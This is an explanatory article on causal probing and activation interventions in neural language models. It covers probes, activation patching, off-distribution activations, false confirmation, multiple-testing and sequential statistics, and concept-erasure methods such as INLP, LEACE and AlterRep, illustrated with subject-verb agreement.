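# Causal probing and activation interventions: off-distribution activations and false confirmation

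## What causal probes and activation interventions are

Causal probing and activation interventions are experimental methods for finding out how a neural network computes its answers. A researcher runs the network on an input, changes some of the numbers it computes partway through, lets the run continue and records what happens to the output. If the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts, the researcher counts that as evidence for the explanation. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate networks' internal computations into algorithms people can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, separates techniques that only observe a network from techniques that intervene on it. Causal probing combines the two by using an observational tool to design an intervention.

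The evidence can mislead in two ways. First, the changed numbers may form a pattern that the network never produces on real input, so the experiment measures the network's response to an artificial state. Second, an explanation may predict the result of every test even though the network reaches its answers by other means.

### One sentence inside a transformer

Suppose a language model has processed "The keys near the cabinet" and must predict the verb that comes next. The correct verb is "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural. But the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would predict "is". Researchers call an intervening noun like "cabinet" an attractor. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) includes a test of the same form ("The farmer near the clerks knows many people") and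 counts an item as solved only if the model gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one for both the singular and the plural version of the subject.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer of the model adds something to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at "cabinet" can bring in information from "keys". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and consist of many small units called neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", measures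 the model's preference for "are" over "is".

An activation is a vector the network computes at one layer and position for a given input. The residual stream after layer 5 at the word "keys" is an activation, and so is the output of a single attention head there.

### What a probe finds, and what it leaves open

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. For grammatical number the simplest version is

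p(plural | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w a vector of learned weights, b a learned constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher leaves the language model frozen, collects activations from sentences whose number is known, fits w and b, and checks the probe on new sentences. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to work of 2015 on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for single words. A year later Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to the inner layers of deep networks.

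In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained such probes on BERT, a twelve-layer model that fills in hidden words. At the position of a noun, a linear probe recovered nearly all the information about its grammatical number at every layer. At the position of a hidden verb, it recovered none at the bottom of the network and nearly all by the middle layers. In the running example, the information that "keys" is plural would therefore reach the verb's position somewhere in the first seven layers.

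But the probe is a separate classifier, trained after the model. Its success shows that the number is decodable, meaning that it can be read from the activation. The model's later layers may not use the number, and there is good evidence that models sometimes don't use decodable information.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every subject was singular, so that subject number could not help with the task. A probe still recovered subject number from one encoder with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of unfiltered data and 50% for guessing. The filter was imperfect, since its automatic labels agreed with the standard ones on only about 88% of sentences, and some of the information came from pre-trained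 word embeddings. Even so, decoding a property from a network does not show that the network uses it, because information can enter from any source and remain there unused.

A more direct test is to remove the property and measure how much the model's performance drops. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* for six linguistic properties in BERT's final representation. A probe predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always choosing the more common answer. Erasing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information cut it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used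 phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the null result applies only to the final representation.

Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes grammatical number along different directions for nouns and for verbs. Erasing the noun directions at the subject hurt number agreement, but erasing the verb directions there did not. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only a probe picks it up.

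### Changing the activation

If the model uses the grammatical number stored at "keys" to choose the verb, changing that stored number should change the verb. Testing this goes beyond correlation to cause, and researchers first did it with probes. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word. They paused the run just after the subject, used a probe to predict the verb's number, and moved the activations slightly in the direction that would make the probe's prediction more correct. Accuracy on a set of difficult agreement sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. They took this as evidence that the probe had found features the network uses. The result at least shows that the edited vectors influence the verb.

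Two other lines of work did not use a probe. One adapted causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020 to study gender bias, and Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues used it to study subject-verb agreement in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They first measured the total effect, which is how much the odds between the two verb forms changed when they changed the subject in the prompt from singular to plural. Then they kept the original prompt and set one neuron to the value it would have had under the changed prompt. The resulting change in the odds is the neuron's indirect effect.

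The other line of work began with Atticus Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. They wrote the proposed explanation as a small causal model, with variables such as "number of the subject", and used interchange interventions to check whether parts of the network behave like those variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later showed in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that mediation, patching and concept erasure all fit into one such framework. They warn against "just-so" stories, which sound right but have no connection to how the model works.

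An interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching. It needs two inputs. Take "The key near the cabinet" as the base and "The keys near the cabinet" as the source. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activation h at some site, then runs it on the base and puts the saved activation in place of the original. With m as the output measure, the effect is

effect = m(base run with h taken from the source run) − m(base run)

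Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is −4 on the base sentence, +4 on the source sentence and +3 after the patch. The patch then has an effect of 7, out of the 8-point difference between the two sentences. A site with an effect near zero either carries no information about grammatical number or carries information that later computation doesn't use to choose the verb.

### An experiment from start to finish

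Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) applied this to Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. Their study follows the usual order of work.

An activation intervention starts with paired inputs that differ in the property being studied and as little else as possible. For subject-verb agreement, these can be sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. The choice of sentences limits which mechanisms the experiment can detect. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent, so an experiment on "The keys are" could miss the mechanism that handles "The keys near the cabinet are".

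To locate the site of the intervention, Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched the residual stream at every layer and position, then the outputs of attention blocks, MLP layers and single heads. Each patch copied the activation from one member of the pair into the run on the other, and they measured the effect on the logit difference. In early layers, the effect was large at the subject noun. From layer 13 on, it was at the last position, and one attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head. That head's output separated singular from plural along a single direction, and a neuron in the same layer's MLP responded to it with positive values for plural subjects and negative values for singular ones.

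They concluded that the head outputs a signal for grammatical number, which later neurons use. To test this, they took the direction computed from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with a singular subject. The predicted verb became plural. This is strong evidence that the direction can control the verb, but more evidence is needed to show that Gemma produces the verb this way on ordinary text.

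### Natural activations

The natural distribution at a site in a model is the distribution of activations that ordinary text produces there. An activation in BERT has 768 coordinates, but natural activations do not fill the 768-dimensional space evenly. Coordinates vary together, and many combinations never occur. The region that natural activations occupy is called the data manifold, and an activation outside it is off-manifold.

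Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a stricter standard. They ask whether an edited activation lies among the natural activations of the class it is supposed to belong to. If an edit is meant to turn "key" into "keys", the resulting vector should resemble those the model produces for plural subjects. A vector that only some unrelated sentence would produce does not meet this standard.

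Nobody has the full distribution of natural activations, so researchers compare edited activations with a finite sample, often from one class of templated prompts. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, drew 300 prompts from templates for each sentence structure. That is a reasonable number for measuring effects, but it represents little of what GPT-2 does on English in general. An activation far from such a sample may be normal for a newspaper article. The sample also varies by chance, so Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with other natural activations as a baseline. For the three common intervention methods they examined, edited activations differed from natural ones by more than this baseline. They add that this alone does not make the methods invalid.

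### Two separate failures

An off-distribution activation is an edited activation that no natural input produces. Grant and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural because they lie on the disc's edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 (about 1.41) from the origin, even though each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally.

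The other failure is false confirmation, in which an explanation predicts every tested output but misdescribes the computation. Suppose a researcher believes that the model makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, and tests this only on "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinets". She copies the complete residual stream at the final position, after the last layer, from one run to the other. The verb changes each time, as the nearest-noun rule predicts. It would also change if the model followed the subject, because the two nouns in each of these sentences have the same number. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) uses a data set for this construction that covers all four combinations of singular and plural, and the two rules predict different verbs for the mixed ones.

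Better sentences do not remove every such ambiguity. Patching the noun "keys" at an early layer might flip the verb, and a natural explanation would be that the verb's position looks the number up directly at the noun. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb's position to the noun in BERT, agreement accuracy fell by only about 10 points. Blocking attention from all positions to the noun cost up to 40. Much of the information apparently travels through other words, and the patch at the noun would flip the verb by either route. (Blocking attention is itself an intervention, and it may put the network in an unusual state of its own.)

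Off-distribution activation concerns where a vector lies, while false confirmation concerns whether an explanation is true, so either failure can occur without the other. In the nearest-noun experiment, every activation is natural because the copied vector comes from a real run and nothing else enters the prediction after the last layer, yet the explanation is wrong. Conversely, suppose the next computation multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a stray component v from the null space of W, meaning that Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the computation proceeds as if v were absent. A correct explanation of that computation remains correct, even though the edited vector may resemble nothing the model produces.

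The two are hardest to notice when they occur together. An off-distribution activation may switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs, and that pathway may happen to push the output toward "are". Grant and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "misleadingly confirmatory". The researcher sees the predicted verb, but the pathway that produced it is active only because of the edit.

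## Choosing the claim the experiment is meant to support

A researcher should settle the claim before designing the intervention because, as Grant and colleagues point out, the harm from off-distribution activations depends on the claim. For example, a hidden pathway that pushes the output toward "are" is no problem for an engineer who only wants plural verbs, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know how the model chooses verbs on its own.

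### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a property is decodable, for example that a probe can predict from the residual stream after layer 8 whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on new sentences, compared with a baseline. The experiment doesn't edit activations, so it doesn't risk pushing them off-manifold.

A control claim concerns the effect of an edit, such as "adding this vector to the head's output makes Gemma 2B predict a plural verb". To support it, a researcher shows that the verb changes on prompts she did not use to find the vector, and that random vectors of the same length do not have this effect. The claim can be true even if the edit produces an off-manifold activation, because it does not depend on how the edit changes the output. It should still specify the edit's strength, since a vector that works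 at one strength may do something else at another, and Grant and colleagues point out that some patching experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. They also describe dormant changes, in which an edit has the intended effect on the tested behaviour but also alters behaviour that nobody tested. Such a change would make "this vector changes nothing except the verb's number" false, even if "this vector makes the verb plural" were true.

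A natural-mechanism claim is that Gemma uses the direction when it processes ordinary text. An off-manifold activation can undermine this claim, because the edit may have worked through a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Some divergence from natural activations is harmless, since later computation may ignore it, but the researcher has to show that. She needs edited activations that resemble natural ones, or evidence that the effect passes through parts of the model that are also active on natural inputs. She should also find that removing the signal makes agreement worse on ordinary sentences.

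The strongest claim, a uniqueness claim, is that one explanation is right and its rivals are wrong. Natural activations are not enough to support it, as the nearest-noun experiment showed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another case. A translation model turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", and a neuron controls the choice of "el". In the paper's hypothetical training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron could detect doctors, which would mean that the model infers gender from profession, or it could detect males, which would not imply bias. Both readings fit all the data, so deciding between them requires sentences that separate the two properties, such as ones about female doctors or male nurses.

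### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs. The first is association (whether A and B occur together), the second is intervention (whether changing A changes B), and the third is the counterfactual (whether B would have been different in this particular case if A had been different). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this to interpretability, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. Here, h is an activation and y is whether the model refuses.

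- For association, the researcher checks whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, she may say that refusal is decodable from this layer.
- For intervention, she sets the activation to a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value that she imposed. A difference shows that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result extends to new jailbreaks.
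- For a counterfactual, she takes one prompt on which the model wrongly complied and asks which activation would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run only.

Decodability claims belong on the first rung of the ladder and control claims on the second. Joshi and colleagues treat steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to shift behaviour, only as evidence of a "control handle", because the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. Uniqueness claims fit the ladder less neatly because they face an identification gap. Several explanations predict the same results, so even an experiment on the correct rung may still only narrow the possibilities to a group of explanations.

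Joshi and colleagues' account of the third rung is open to dispute. They argue that patching cannot be used to answer counterfactual questions without a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. But a transformer's forward pass is deterministic once the prompt is fixed, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced does seem to answer the question for that activation. Answering a counterfactual about a concept, such as what the model would have output if it had represented the subject as plural, also requires an account of which activations carry the concept. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

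Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers word their claims. Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned a rung of the causal ladder to each claim's method and a rung to its wording. "Is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording was on a higher rung than the method. Excluding cases that rested only on conventional phrasing reduced this to 47.0%, and they give 47–54% as the robust range.

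The uncertainty is probably wider than that. When seven language models classified the same claims from identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Opus 4.5 itself at 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues also classify "X encodes Y" as an association claim in their checklist for authors, but as a counterfactual claim in their audit. The audit is better evidence that the field's vocabulary is unsettled than that half its claims are too strong. Joshi and colleagues likewise warn against reading it as a judgment on the findings themselves.

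### Stating the assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to address the identification gap. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question. A hidden pathway violates the second assumption, which they call pathway exclusivity, so a large change in the logit difference cannot confirm that the assumption holds.

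Under this proposal, authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name their identification strategy. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each. For every core assumption, they would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the finding that would count against it. (In the paper's opening, the requirement is only to test or stress at least one.) Finally, they would explain how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

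Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten well-known papers that Lin and Liu had picked deliberately. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions; six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness or an ablation effect as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so partially. The other two, both critiques of methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate.

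The second audit used two human coders and covered 30 papers. Again they found no section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for an identification argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. They also agreed little on disclosure (Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The smaller audit is therefore better evidence on that point, because its coder searched the main texts.

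Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language, which seems right for control claims, since these need few assumptions about mechanism. The second objection is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that they only ask authors to write down the assumptions their interventions already require. The third is that disclosure sections would become boilerplate. Their answer relies on reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, but they offer no evidence that reviewers would.

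Joshi and colleagues discuss a related objection from researchers who judge interpretability by success on practical proxy tasks. They reply that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

### What to fix before the run

The causal model is specified first, because it has to predict an output for every planned intervention, and the input pairs are then chosen based on it. For at least some pairs, rival models must predict a different output, as the nearest-noun rule does when one noun is singular and the other plural.

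The researcher also has to specify how she will sample the interventions. Each sampling scheme measures something different, so two schemes can give very different results that are both correct. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed a network that classifies handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then swapped activations between images in both the original and the compressed network, and counted how often the two networks gave the same answer. The best method gave 99.0% agreement when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

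The choice of site can depend on details that a paper omits or misstates. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) traces social bias to individual attention heads and checks its own selection of heads for a Qwen model. Repeating the selection as described recovered only 3 of the 10 heads. The description specified a reference from the matching layer, but the original run had used one from the final layer. Switching to the final-layer reference, with no other change, recovered 7.

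The definition of an effect matters as much. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compares two definitions of a head's indirect effect on this task in GPT-2. A head in layer 9 ranks first under one definition and twelfth under the other. If a researcher tries both and reports only the more convenient one, readers cannot tell that she made a choice.

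Finally, the researcher sets aside a test set, which she uses only once, after choosing the site, direction and strength of the edit. It should contain new nouns and preferably new sentence structures. Otherwise, a direction that depends on quirks of the original templates will also pass the test.

### Successes by chance

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them affects the verb and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, she should expect about 7 to pass. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or more than 99.9%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each head would have to pass at 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

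Searching over directions is harder to correct for, because there are infinitely many. A linear probe on a 768-dimensional activation can perfectly separate almost any 769 examples, however the researcher labels them, so perfect accuracy on 500 training sentences is no evidence for the claim. Testing on a held-out set corrects for the search, because training has already fixed the one direction being tested.

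Searching for the largest effect inflates its estimated size, and correcting the significance threshold does not fix this. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) handles the two problems separately. It tests whether language models' activations show that a question is underspecified, and selects the best layer from sweeps of 33 to 65. Its weakest headline result easily passes a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/49. The scores for transfer to new subject areas remain optimistic, so the paper treats them as upper bounds. Picking the best layer raises these scores, which works against the paper's conclusion that the signal transfers poorly in some cases.

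Studies with many hypotheses can also separate planned tests from exploratory ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) designates 95 of its 153 tests as confirmatory. It corrects them together for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those declared significant.

### Looking repeatedly and choosing adaptively

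Researchers often check their results while an experiment is running and stop when the numbers look good. An ordinary confidence interval assumes they fixed the number of trials in advance. Asiaee adapts methods from sequential statistics that allow for repeated checks.

Each trial must give a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the model's answer matched the causal model's prediction. The target θ is the average score over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. After n trials fixed in advance, the observed average lies within

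√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow a look after every trial, Asiaee spreads the permitted error δ over all possible stopping points. The nth look gets δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The margin becomes

bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

and holds at every n simultaneously. With δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, the fixed margin is 0.030 and the anytime margin is 0.070. An observed accuracy of 0.96 would then support "at least 0.93" if the researcher had committed to 2,000 trials, but only "at least 0.89" if she had been free to stop whenever she liked. Scanning all 144 heads adds little to this: replacing δ with δ/144 widens the anytime margin to 0.078.

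These margins are wide because they ignore how much the scores vary. Asiaee's second method tests each candidate average m with an imaginary series of bets. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and after n trials has

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where Yₜ is the score on trial t and λₜ is a stake chosen before seeing it. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The researcher can therefore reject m as soon as the capital reaches 20, for δ = 0.05. Suppose that every trial succeeds, m is 0.90 and the stake stays at 0.5, the largest that Asiaee allows. The capital grows by 5% per trial and passes 20 after 62 trials. In Asiaee's digit experiment, an unpruned copy of the network, which never disagreed with the original, needed 64 trials to certify at least 90% agreement, compared with 889 under the wider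 margin.

Asiaee also applied both methods to circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference between a corrupted and a clean prompt that patching restored. A circuit of 13 heads averaged 0.972. Certifying an average of at least 0.90 took 102 trials with betting and 1,875 with the wider margin. In a separate check on the digit network, he looked at the results after every 10 trials and stopped as soon as the interval appeared to exclude a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals still contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

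A researcher may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this if the researcher draws a fixed share of trials from the original distribution and weights each score by the intervention's original probability divided by its probability under the new sampling. The weighted average then still estimates θ. In Asiaee's comparisons, this did not reduce the number of trials needed. Showing that agreement was below 70% took a median of 88 trials with plain random sampling and 118 with sampling adjusted in response to earlier failures.

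None of this shows whether the explanation is correct. Asiaee states explicitly that his method addresses estimation and not identification, and a patch that works through a hidden pathway would be certified just as quickly. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 can also remove a warning sign. In the earlier pair of sentences, the logit difference was −4 on the base and +4 on the source. A patch that produces +9 overshoots the source sentence by 5 points, which may mean that the edited activation is far from any natural activation, but it is averaged in as a perfect score of 1.

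## Erasing or rewriting a property found by a probe

With the claim fixed, the researcher has to build an edit, and a probe offers a way to do it. The probe has learned a boundary between the activations of singular and plural subjects. Nullifying methods use the boundary to erase the property, so that the activation no longer indicates whether the subject was "key" or "keys". Counterfactual methods use it to rewrite the property, so that an activation from a sentence about keys indicates a single key. If the model relies on the property, erasure should make its choice of verb less accurate, and rewriting should make it choose the other verb. ("Counterfactual" is the customary name. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that such edits really belong on Pearl's second rung, intervention.)

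### Null-space projection and amnesic probing

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP) in 2020 as a way to remove bias from models. It starts with a linear probe whose weight vector w has length 1. The number w · h shows how far an activation h lies toward the plural side, and the edit subtracts that part of h:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Suppose w · h is −1.5 for "The key near the cabinet" and +2 for "The keys near the cabinet". The edit makes it 0 for every sentence, so this probe always gives the same answer. Another direction may still separate singular from plural subjects. The researcher therefore trains a new probe on the edited activations, projects out its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common class.

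Any damage to an activation may lower performance, so amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues built on INLP, compares the drop after erasing a property with the drop after removing an equal number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes a further control, in which the researcher adds the correct labels to the edited activations. This should restore performance if the missing property caused the drop.

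They ran the full procedure on BERT for three properties: a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, its fine-grained part of speech and its coarse part of speech. They compared INLP with two newer methods: LEACE, which has a mathematical guarantee, and mean projection, which needs no trained probe. For each class, mean projection takes the difference between the class's average activation and the average of all the others, and projects out that direction. The unedited model predicted 94.12% of words correctly.

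| Property erased | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
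| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

In the reproduction, removing random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties. This is unsurprising, because removing 765 independent directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves only three, so there is almost nothing left to test. In Elazar and colleagues' original run, the fine part-of-speech result looked like a clear success, with 12.31% accuracy after INLP and 56.47% after random removal. The same comparison failed in the reproduction, where INLP needed more projections.

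Mean projection and LEACE passed the random-removal test for all three properties, so the evidence that BERT's predictions depend on part of speech still holds. But erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy only to 87% or 90% with these newer methods, compared with 62% in the original study. Much of the original drop probably came from damage to other information, although the newer methods may also leave more of the property encoded nonlinearly.

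Adding the correct labels supported the same conclusion. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87.06% after INLP, 96.75% after mean projection, and 96.58% after LEACE. The last two figures are higher than the unedited model's, so the labels must contribute some accuracy of their own. Comparing the methods is therefore more informative than looking at any single recovery.

### What LEACE guarantees

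Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an edit prevents every linear probe from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if it gives all classes the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss function, including the logistic loss that most probes minimise. They call this condition linear guardedness.

The main step of the proof uses Jensen's inequality to show that a linear probe's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by the mean of its class. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes every activation the same vector, so the probe can do no better than a constant answer.

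For a property with two values, their formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the mean plural activation minus the mean singular one, μ the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix. The fraction measures how far an activation lies toward the plural side. If the two classes are equally common, it is ½ for the mean plural activation and −½ for the mean singular one, so the edit moves both means to μ. The matrix Σ⁻¹ takes account of how much activations vary in each direction. Because of it, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that achieves linear guardedness.

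The guarantee does not cover nonlinear functions. Suppose that after the edit, one coordinate is 0 for every singular subject and either −2 or +2, equally often, for plural ones. Both classes have mean 0, so a trained logistic probe gives this coordinate zero weight. But two neurons in an MLP layer could detect whether the value is far from 0, which separates the classes perfectly. The rest of a transformer contains many such layers, so the model may still use a property that no linear probe finds.

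He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit. A linear probe fitted to that same data will score at chance by construction, so a chance score there is no evidence that erasure worked on new sentences.

### When the probe learns a correlated property

Erasure can also remove the wrong property if the probe relies on one correlated with the intended property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the intended property is enough for perfect accuracy.

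A two-coordinate example shows why. Let the first coordinate encode the subject's number and the second the number of the nearest noun. Sentences with two plural nouns lie at (1, 0.5), and those with two singular nouns lie at (−1, −0.5). Mixed sentences are rarer, with "The keys near the cabinet" at (2, −0.5) and "The key near the cabinets" at (−2, 0.5). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four points correctly, and the closest points are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that points along (1, 0.5) also classifies them correctly, but its closest points are 1.12 away. Common training methods favour the larger distance, so they produce the tilted probe.

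Projecting out the tilted direction moves "The keys near the cabinet" from (2, −0.5) to (0.6, −1.2). Some of the signal for the subject's number remains, and the signal for the nearest noun's number more than doubles. Sentences whose two nouns agree in number move to (0, 0) and lose both properties. Kumar and colleagues showed that later rounds of INLP can't repair this kind of damage, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activation.

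To find out how much this matters in practice, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that could not be using the property under study. One of them, based on a relative of BERT, RoBERTa, judged whether one sentence contradicts another. The property to erase was the presence of negation words such as "never", which often occur with contradiction. They trained the classifier on examples with only one value of that property, so it had no reason to rely on it. Erasing the property with INLP should therefore not have changed its accuracy. But wherever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, accuracy eventually fell to random guessing. On two tasks with tweets, it fell below 60%.

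Amnesic probing would have wrongly counted these drops as evidence that the classifiers used the erased property. The random-direction test is unlikely to catch this error, because erasing a few random directions would miss the task's own features and leave accuracy high. Stopping INLP early isn't safe either. In a synthetic task with a correlation of 80%, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round, and by then the classifier depended more on the unwanted property than it had before the first projection.

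Kumar and colleagues recommend running any erasure method on a classifier that is known not to use the property, to check that its behaviour stays the same. They also propose a spuriousness score,

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the correlation and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. Accuracies of 60% and 80% would give a score of 0.25.

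LEACE does not use a trained probe, but a related conflict arises when a researcher wants to erase the number of the nearest noun and keep the number of the subject. Let the average of any linear score computed from the activation be aS + cN, where S is 1 for plural subjects and N is 1 for plural nearest nouns. Let β be the share of plural subjects among sentences with a plural nearest noun, minus their share among the other sentences. LEACE makes the mean score equal for singular and plural nearest nouns, so aβ + c must be 0. If a = 2 and β = 0.4, then c = −0.8, and the nearest noun still shifts the score by 0.8 among sentences with the same subject number. When β is not zero, c can be zero only if a is also zero, which erases the subject's number.

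He and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-valued properties and tested it on image models, using data that included chest X-rays. After LEACE had erased whether a patient had a chest tube, trying to recover that fact worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone. However, chest tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the means separately within each value of the property to be kept. In an agreement experiment, this would mean erasing the nearest noun's number separately for singular and plural subjects, and checking each group for remaining traces of it.

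### Rewriting the property

AlterRep, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts with the probe directions that INLP has found. INLP deletes the part of the activation along each direction. AlterRep puts it back on the chosen side of the boundary. To make a subject plural, the edit is

h′ = Ph + α (|w₁ · h| w₁ + … + |wᵣ · h| wᵣ)

where Ph is what remains after INLP, w₁ to wᵣ are the probe directions and α sets the strength. For a singular subject, the plus sign becomes a minus. With one probe, α = 1 and w · h = −1.5, the edited activation has w · h′ = +1.5, so it is a mirror image of the original across the boundary.

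A probe with a curved boundary has no single direction to reverse, so researchers follow its gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇ₕ L(g(h), z′))

Here g is the probe, z′ is the value it should output after the edit, and L is its loss for that value. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by ε in the direction that lowers the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, clips the coordinates to keep them within ε of their original values.

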